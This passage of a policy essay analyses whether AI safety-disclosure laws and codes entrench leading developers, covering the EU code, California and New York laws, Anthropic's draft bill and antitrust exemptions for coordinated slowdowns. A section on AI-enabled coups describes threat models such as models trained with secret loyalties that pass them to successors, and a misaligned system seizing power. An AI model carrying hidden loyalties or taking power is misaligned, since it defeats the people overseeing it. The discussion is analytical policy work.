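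But the code makes several allowances for developers behind the frontier. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so this exemption could spare many challengers the cost of guarding their weights against theft. A company that catches up with the leaders loses the exemption.

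A provider can also avoid some work, such as publishing summaries of its framework and report, by showing that its model is as safe as an earlier one. This probably helps incumbents more, because the comparison requires detailed knowledge of the earlier model. Google has many earlier models of its own, while a newcomer might have to use someone else's open-weight model.

Samwald and colleagues also allow a provider to use an alternative method, including a cheaper one, if it can demonstrate that the results are at least as good. That could help a startup with an automated test, but the startup has to pay for the demonstration.

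### Simplified terms for small firms

The code has lighter terms for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The EU defines small and medium-sized companies as those with fewer than 250 employees and limited sales or assets, so an independent laboratory with 200 employees and €20 million in sales would qualify even if it had raised €1 billion from investors.

Smaller signatories may put less detail in their model reports, to the extent that their size makes this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with giving outside evaluators access to their models. A larger signatory can meet the code's governance requirements by assigning oversight of systemic risk to a board committee and day-to-day monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. In a small firm, one board member can handle oversight, and the code doesn't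 bar the executive in charge of monitoring from also running research.

ACT, a trade association for app developers, complained that a draft had few concrete tools or simpler requirements for small firms, and so effectively held them to the same standards as major developers. The final terms partly address this complaint by reducing the paperwork and the number of managers a small firm needs, but the firm still has to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, which is likely to cost more. It is also unclear how much detail a small firm may leave out of its report, so a cautious founder might leave out very little.

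### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati note that it announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final, and Khayat, a lawyer in France, dates its refusal of the finished code to July 18. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in an earlier lobbying paper obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory.

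On September 9, 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Meta still had not signed, and xAI was still signed up to only one chapter. De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that in August Meta did accept a separate EU code, on labeling AI-generated content.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the code. By September, eight of them, including Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing, were no longer on the list, and one new company had joined. None of the eight is a leading developer. The Commission gives no reason for the departures, and some of these companies may never have needed to sign, so the departures don't show that the code was too expensive for small companies.

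### What a signature is worth

The Commission mainly checks whether companies that sign the code are following it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the code is obeying the law. This slightly overstates the benefit, because under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

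Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A laboratory that signs in 2027 won't get this grace period and could be fined from the start, though the Commission could still choose to be lenient.

A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report what it has done and explain why that is enough, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. So a company that rejects the code may still have to measure itself against it. Meta has enough lawyers to do this work, but a startup would probably find it cheaper to sign.

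The code could become binding in other ways. The Commission can give it general validity through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory expects the code to influence the EU's formal technical standards, which will eventually offer another way to demonstrate compliance. Nemitz and Oueslati think American judges will treat a failure to follow the code as evidence of negligence and award punitive damages. They seem overconfident, since no court has to adopt a voluntary European code as its standard of care. But if courts did, the leading companies' practices could affect startups that no disclosure law covers.

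### Cheap rules and modest frameworks

The best argument for basing rules on existing practice is that at least one company has already shown that the practice is possible. Legislators who invent their own requirements may demand a test that doesn't exist, or one that is expensive and uninformative. Copying what companies already do also keeps the total cost low.

Making the rules stricter wouldn't necessarily help newcomers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code will push leading developers toward safer practices than they have now. If so, it will cost them money too. If a stricter rule added $5 million to everyone's costs in the earlier example, the incumbent would pay $5.2 million instead of $200,000, and the newcomer $21 million instead of $16 million. The newcomer's bill would fall from 80 times the incumbent's to about four times.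 But the newcomer would still pay $15.8 million more than the incumbent, and would have to raise an extra $5 million before it could compete.

The cost to a newcomer depends largely on whether the law requires it to match the leaders' practices or just to write down its own. Under SB 53, a challenger could publish a short document with a few basic tests and promise nothing more. The law also gives large developers a reason to promise less, because it can penalize them for breaking voluntary commitments. If Anthropic trimmed its framework for that reason, customers and regulators would have a lower standard to hold newcomers to, but the public would lose some of the protection the law was meant to provide.

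California's revenue threshold gives challengers more time as well. By the time a developer passes it, even the full $16 million program would cost no more than 3.2% of a year's sales. The EU has no such threshold, so a laboratory with €20 million in sales that signs the code for a systemic-risk model must use state-of-the-art methods that its largest competitors helped develop.

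## Which companies backed the rules and which fought them

The companies' lobbying offers a test of the three views. If disclosure rules protect incumbents, the largest developers should ask for disclosure mandates, low coverage thresholds and duties they already meet, because these would raise their rivals' costs. If legislators have targeted the rules well, the largest developers should resist them or accept them reluctantly, because those developers bear the compliance costs. If companies mainly capture rules by weakening them, they should fight binding duties at first and later support mild ones, especially when a mild federal law would displace stricter state laws.

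Opposition from Google or Meta is consistent with both a well-aimed bill and an attempt to weaken one, so it can't show which is true. A company's position on a rule also shows only what the company wants, but a rule can entrench a company that fought it.

### From Brussels to SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable AI models. Stigler would have expected an industry leader to ask for that. In Europe, however, OpenAI had asked for less regulation. It told European officials in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine, which obtained the paper, reported in June 2023 that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently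 high-risk. The paper may not have caused that change.

AI companies split over California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener on August 21, 2024, that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it on behalf of startups. The firm's guide to an early version of the bill, *SB 1047: What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, warned that developers would have to certify before training that a model would not provide hazardous capabilities, and that anyone who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new state regulator could go to jail for perjury.

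In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, including by limiting the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it requested, and dropped the new regulator and the perjury penalty. Dario Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was little more than a year old, wrote that California should probably pass the bill.

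OpenAI and Google, the companies with the most to protect in 2024, fought SB 1047, the heavier rule, while two younger companies trying to catch up with them supported it. If Sacks's accusation were right, we would expect nearly the opposite. But Amodei and Musk had both warned about AI risks for years, and Musk was suing OpenAI, so their support may have had little to do with the market. Anthropic's amendments also weakened the bill, and when the company endorsed SB 53 a year later, it praised that bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

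### SB 53, RAISE and Illinois

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, while legislators were still working on it. The company called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable start, but it worried that the threshold might miss some powerful models and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

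In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so the proposal would have saved it more work than it would have saved a newcomer that had signed neither. A newcomer could still have signed the code later.

The loudest opposition came from trade associations, which can make it hard to tell what an individual company wants. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. The changes went beyond the audits and penalties. A later investigation, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), describes how late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who could claim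 whistleblower protection. Narrowing this protection doesn't hurt startups, so it fits the view that companies seek weaker rules for themselves.

Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticized the bill on social media. He thought state proposals should focus narrowly on transparency and warned that multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". This was Perault's argument, and Clark made it four months before Sacks accused Anthropic of harming startups. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on compute for final training runs. He called the claim that it would burden startups a falsehood spread by lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul agreed on milder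 amendments in December 2025.

The Illinois law, SB 315, fits this pattern less well because it requires an audit that the other states had left out. In June 2026, a month before Governor Pritzker signed it, OpenAI praised it along with the California and New York laws as a model for Congress. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had supported several recent state laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices. By then both companies publicly favored rules that they or their peers had resisted in stronger forms, but OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the state laws and then preempt them.

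### Political money

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. The network began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. One of its first targets was Bores, who was running for Congress.

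In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and opposes broad preemption. The donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then. Meta funded its own committees to back industry-friendly candidates.

Most of this money came from people who wanted lighter regulation, which is hard to explain if disclosure rules are a cheap way for incumbents to keep out rivals. But Brockman was spending his own money, not OpenAI's, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups as well as in OpenAI. Donors also care about other issues, such as taxes and data centers. The donations are therefore better evidence of whom these people wanted to elect than of their views on safety frameworks.

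### The June 2026 frameworks

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its proposal for a federal law, on June 2, 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft the same week. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

OpenAI called its plan "reverse federalism". It argued that states had tested the rules, so Congress should adopt them nationally and stop the states from regulating the same risks. Under the plan, large developers would publish safety frameworks and pay for an independent audit every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate each frontier model before release.

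Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision reading in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that this evaluation would have little force, because the center couldn't block a release and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The developers would also help write the federal evaluation methods. Khan warned that those methods might take years to develop while preemption could take effect at once, leaving a period in which neither the states nor Washington had working rules.

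OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan answers that the audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" when a startup reached the frontier, and that nobody can judge the effect until OpenAI says where the threshold would be and who would pay. That seems right, because the plan leaves the threshold to Congress and could satisfy or alarm Sacks depending on where Congress set it.

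Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's plan. The framework combined a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a financial test, and listed several ways for the government to block a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted "to lock in its own dominance".

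Some of the framework's duties would be awkward for Anthropic. The company would have to publish a risk report every six months, let an outside evaluator publicly dispute the report's conclusions, and face penalties that grow with worldwide revenue. The framework also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluators, a problem that later embarrassed the company. It suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. It also said Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures.

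### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, was supposed to put the June framework into legal language. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But on several points the bill required less of Anthropic than either the framework or the FRONTIER Act did.

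| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possible licensing, pooled funding | Independent auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators register and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
| Blocking a model | Agency orders or lawsuits, with safeguards | Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict it | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
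| State laws | Preempt narrowly, and only with a strong federal law | Preempts new duties on disclosure, audits and incidents | Preempts similar duties, and state orders suspending models for catastrophic risk |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered; agency rules possible | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

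The draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and examine the developers' models from time to time. Evaluators would not need a license or need to meet any government standard. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

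Cheap audits would be bad for safety but good for competition. If any firm can register as an auditor, a startup that becomes a covered developer is less likely to face the auditor shortage and high fees that a licensing system could cause. Open registration, which angered safety advocates, therefore makes the draft less likely to entrench Anthropic.

An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge for an order against the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what it would have to prove:

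- the danger is foreseeable and imminent;
- it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Weighing harms this way could also favor incumbents, because blocking a model with 100 million users would disrupt far more people than blocking a challenger's new one. A judge might therefore hesitate longer to block the incumbent's model, even if both were equally dangerous.

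The draft would preempt the same state frontier-safety laws as the FRONTIER Act, but it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Other federal agencies and officials couldn't suspend one on their own either. Anthropic had a particular reason to want that protection, because earlier in 2026 the government had used an export-control directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Limiting such orders would also protect every other frontier developer.

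Although the draft was weaker in other ways, Hashim thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements and in how it dealt with models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

### Too weak and too broad

Safety advocates objected that the draft required too little, while Sacks objected that too many companies would have to comply. Both could be right, because a law can impose light duties on too many companies.

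If the draft kept the framework's financial test, its reach was much narrower than Sacks suggested. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese journalist, named just five companies that would qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It still argued that the draft favored them, because companies already involved could adapt at the lowest cost and latecomers would have to pay heavily to enter. But a latecomer would not face that cost until its AI revenue or research spending passed the financial test. The commentary makes a better point about the blocking power, noting that no publicly known AI safety incident had met the draft's standard.

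The draft imposed light duties and, because of its financial test, covered very few companies. The theory of capture by weakening would predict this from a company that expects Congress to legislate. Hashim reached much the same conclusion, describing a company hurt by an unpredictable executive branch and now focused on protecting itself.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered within days. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, he said lawmakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He defended the casualty and damage thresholds as coming from California law, but agreed it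 was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino made no such promise about the court test. He wanted courts to be able to act as quickly on AI as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers, while guarding against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz replied that even in workplace safety the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that an AI mistake could be permanent. Cimino also said the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That appears to conflict with reports that no other agency could suspend a model, unless the bill's wording made an exception for those powers.

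Amodei has since gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development when safety requires it. It did not include a new version of the bill. Amodei also wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

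In early December Amodei admitted that Anthropic had made mistakes with the draft. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report that reprints his post in translation, says he regretted presenting it as if it were a complete bill and conceded that its preemption clause was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation, and said it would support or try to amend state and federal bills that fit the five elements. He described the company's earlier approach as a pragmatic search for the strictest rules that could pass.

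### Why support reveals so little

Anthropic might support disclosure rules for several reasons at once:

- **Belief in the rule.** Amodei may simply think that companies should have to disclose risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic kept arguing for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.
- **Fear of something worse.** A company that expects Congress to give regulators power over releases may offer a milder bill first.
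- **A single national standard.** Complying with one federal law costs less than following the laws of several states, even for a company that dislikes both.
- **Advantage over rivals.** The company may expect the rule to cost its competitors more.

Each of these motives could lead to the same endorsement, so a statement of support is much weaker evidence of sincerity than accepting an expensive duty that rivals don't face. Some made-up percentages illustrate the difference. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking an advantage. If a sincere company would endorse a law like SB 53 90% of the time and an advantage-seeking one 80% of the time, an endorsement raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If a sincere company would accept the expensive duty 50% of the time and an advantage-seeking one 10% of the time, accepting it raises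 the probability from 50% to 83%.

Opposition is ambiguous too. OpenAI may have fought SB 1047 because the bill was badly written, because it would have been expensive, or because OpenAI really preferred federal rules. OpenAI's later support for preemption is consistent with all three explanations.

Anthropic's support for the law could also be both sincere and self-interested. A company that already pays for safety and disclosure programs benefits when the law makes Google and xAI pay for them too. Anthropic could want that advantage and still be right that the public needs the law.

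Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower development, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. That is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't work for AI companies, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular rule would hold back a startup.

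### Choices that would separate the motives

The thresholds a company asks for are more informative than its slogans. A company that wanted to burden startups would ask Congress to cover small developers and oppose revenue exemptions. Anthropic did the reverse when it proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption. Anthropic's June framework would put no duties on a startup below the financial thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a startup that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report and report incidents, even if it had little revenue.

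The framework is stricter than the FRONTIER Act on well-funded challengers. It would fully cover a new laboratory with no revenue that spent more than $1 billion a year on research, while the Act would keep that laboratory in its lowest tier. If Anthropic wanted to slow down its most threatening future competitors, it would draw the line roughly there. But a company spending that much could easily afford the paperwork, and there is also an innocent reason for the spending test, because such a laboratory could build a dangerous model before it sold anything.

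A company would reveal more by accepting or opposing duties that fall only on itself, or only on itself and its largest rivals. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require only "very large" developers to have a licensed verifier. A company seeking an advantage over smaller rivals would have little reason to support this requirement, and one seeking weaker rules would try to remove it. Anthropic's October draft did not include licensed verifiers, so supporting them now would be better evidence that the company had changed its position than another essay would be.

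A company's position on preemption can help show whether it mainly wants one national standard. If it does, it should accept a strict federal law that overrides state laws, but oppose a federal floor that lets states go further. OpenAI's blueprint fits this motive fairly well. Amodei's latest position doesn't, since a floor would leave Anthropic facing different state laws. The October draft did fit it, however, and he changed his position only after a public backlash. Supporting a state bill stricter than the draft would make the change more credible.

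Companies can also take on costs before any law requires them to. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which costs it money without directly raising anyone else's costs. In a newsletter published with his article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of this arrangement to bank supervision, arguing that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic could answer this by supporting a law that lets the evaluators' findings lead to penalties without a long court case.

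The effect of the speed limits that Amodei proposes depends on which developers they cover. A waiting period for only the most capable models would slow Anthropic and give its competitors time to catch up. One that applied to every developer could keep them in their current order, with Anthropic in front. The version that Anthropic asks Congress to pass will therefore be better evidence of its motives than its support for SB 53 was.

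## Whether entrenchment would add to the power of the leading developers

If a disclosure rule kept a serious challenger out of the market, customers would have less choice and might pay more. Some AI safety researchers have a larger worry that the people who control the most capable models could use them to take over a country.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organization Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and employees can leak the plan. AI systems able to do these people's jobs would remove that check, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

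- A head of state or a company's leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would seem to serve its users until it had a chance to help one person or group. If AI systems build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, that nobody else could match.

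Competition helps most against exclusive access, because several companies with similar models can defend against one another. It helps less when a president demands obedient systems, because the army might buy all its AI from one supplier even if there are many.

The main objection is that AI companies have no armies and governments can overrule them, as the US government did in 2026 when it suspended access to two Anthropic models. This is only partly reassuring, because Davidson and colleagues also worry about governments. Their argument depends on AI becoming able to replace soldiers and officials, which hasn't happened.

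These researchers fear concentrated power but still want more disclosure. They recommend that developers share information about what their models can do, how they intend the models to behave and how they use their computing power. They also want developers to check models for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities.

California's SB 53 requires only part of this. It doesn't make developers disclose how they use their computing power, and its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't fit coups well. The definition covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but executives directing a coup would be overseeing the model closely. A developer could therefore comply with the law without checking its models for secret loyalties.

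### What already keeps challengers out

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found fierce competition among the leading developers but expected economies of scale to push the market toward fewer companies. Training a model costs a lot, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost furthest. They also worried about large technology companies that supply both the computing power and the models.

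| Barrier | How it favors incumbents | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | They can afford larger training runs and reserve scarce chips | Cheaper chips, better algorithms, open-weight models |
| Capital | They can pay for failed experiments out of sales or large investments | Investors willing to back a new team |
| Talent | They employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model | Staff leaving to start companies, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI |
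| Data | They learn from millions of users and can buy licenses | Public data and data generated by other models |
| Distribution | Google can put its model in its own search engine and phones | Business customers that can switch models easily |
| Compliance | They already have lawyers, safety staff and documents | Exemptions and automated tools |

Compliance appears to cost far less than compute. At the 2026 prices assumed earlier, the 10²⁷ operations used to develop a leading model cost about $500 million, or 100 times a yearly compliance bill of $5 million. The law could still deter a challenger that expected barely to break even, but the price of chips will stop far more companies.

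One reply is that legislators control compliance costs but have little control over chip prices. Even a small barrier is worth removing if the public gets nothing for it, so the usefulness of the disclosures matters even when compliance costs are low.

Challengers can also avoid much of the training cost by starting from an open-weight model, and the best of these are only months behind the leaders. How much those months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, as cited in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). At that rate, a developer six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. If AI that improves itself cut the doubling time to one month, the same developer could handle tasks 64 times as long. A challenger that seems close today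 could quickly become irrelevant, which is part of why Davidson and colleagues worry about exclusive access.

### Fewer challengers and more scrutiny

A disclosure rule can reduce the number of challengers, and it can also make it harder for the remaining companies to hide what they are doing. A simple formula puts the two effects together:

risk of abuse = chance that one developer gets far ahead × chance that nobody then stops it from abusing its lead

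To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that one developer gains a runaway lead and a 50% chance that it would then abuse its power unchecked, so the overall risk is 5%. Suppose also that a transparency rule deters a few challengers and raises the chance of a runaway lead to 10.5%. If the publicity from the rule cuts the chance of unchecked abuse to 45%, the overall risk falls to about 4.7%. If it cuts that chance only to 49%, the overall risk rises to about 5.1%. The rule lowers the overall risk only if it brings the chance of unchecked abuse below about 47.6%.

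Publicity restrains a developer only if someone can act on what is published. Voters might learn that a company has a dangerous lead and have no legal way to restrain it. But California can go to court to penalize a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and employees can compare what the company has publicly promised with what they see at work. Rivals can also notice misleading claims about a model's abilities, and they have a strong incentive to point them out.

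California requires only developers above a revenue threshold to publish a safety framework, so the requirement deters few challengers. But a laboratory with billions in funding and few sales could keep its best model for itself and gain a dangerous lead without ever publishing one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a laboratory.

Who reads the reports also matters. A company with exclusive access to a powerful model might use it internally long before releasing it, so reports on internal use would probably give the earliest warning. California keeps those reports confidential. Confidential reports may be enough if the danger comes from the company, because officials can ask follow-up questions and see details that would be unsafe to publish. They help much less if the danger comes from officials themselves, who would know what the model could do while the public didn't.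 Also sending them to legislators from more than one party would reduce that risk without making the reports public.

SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents. A company could plausibly claim that its plans for using compute are a trade secret, even though those plans could show that it was devoting most of its chips to an unannounced project. Banning redactions would be a mistake, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help a thief or a terrorist. It would be better to let an independent evaluator read the complete document and say publicly whether the redactions hide anything important.

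### Why people who fear different risks disagree

Someone who mainly fears a race between developers may accept having fewer of them. Felstead describes the race as a collective action problem, in which every laboratory would be better off if all slowed down, but each thinks it should keep going. A 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Fortune (2026) similarly explains that laboratories wanted the government to step in after the Hugging Face breach because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less careful rivals.

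A small group of developers should find it easier to agree. If one check serves both companies, five developers need ten pairwise checks to verify one another, while three developers need only three. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to develop AI by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, found that adding teams can increase the danger and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Under that model, a rule requiring companies to publish their test results could make the race more dangerous even if it deterred nobody.

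However, two companies can race as hard as ten if each thinks the winner will take the whole market. American disclosure laws also do little to reduce the number of developers in China. Europe's top antitrust enforcer says competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Companies do have a reason to be careful if customers can leave for a safer developer, but that works better for faults customers notice than for a model's ability to help make a pathogen.

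People who mainly fear misuse have a different reason to accept fewer developers. Each additional company with a dangerous model increases the chance that someone could steal a model or a customer could get around its safeguards. But having fewer developers reduces these risks only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities, perhaps within months. Concentration also leaves more of the world depending on the security of two or three companies.

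Losing a capable challenger is a serious problem for anyone who mainly fears a seizure of power, because that challenger might have been the only one able to match a dominant company. The best objection is that more developers also means more chances for one of them to attempt a takeover. If each had an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 3% with three developers and 10% with ten. Having more developers is therefore safer only if it lowers each attempt's chance of success enough to offset the additional attempts. Ten developers could probably stop one another if they were equally strong, but might not if one were far ahead of the other nine.

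These fears also overlap. A group using AI to seize power would have to trust systems that few outsiders could check, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. So even someone worried only about AI escaping human control has reason to care who controls the companies.

### Asking permission to slow down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for an exemption from antitrust law so that competing developers could slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also said that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

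Felstead explains why a joint pause could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Citing safety may not help, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

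The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each company decides alone to pause, there is no agreement to challenge, but competitors may not follow. A pause is easier to defend if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which orders a pause when a model fails a test. A formal agreement between the companies carries the greatest risk, because the monitoring and penalties that would make it work are also good evidence that it exists.

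Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that some customers have sued the four companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a product that stops improving gets less for the same price. But public calls for a slowdown don't prove that the companies agreed on one.

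### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced an exemption on July 23, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- **Sharing.** Companies could exchange information or assistance about AI security risks, including model theft, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control.
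- **Slowing down.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI to reduce those risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

A company that used the exemption as a defense in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the company failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to worsen AI security risks overall.

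*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a release from Schiff's office, emphasizes the theft of American technology by foreign laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American models. It compares the bill to a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill. Its House cosponsors include Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act.

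Congress had considered the idea earlier in the year. Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption as an amendment in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Gold (2026) reports that senators also sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI through the annual defense bill.

### The cartel charge

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made the strongest accusation against companies seeking such antitrust exemptions. He said that companies that want both regulation and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. By October, the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.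 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organize safety talks.

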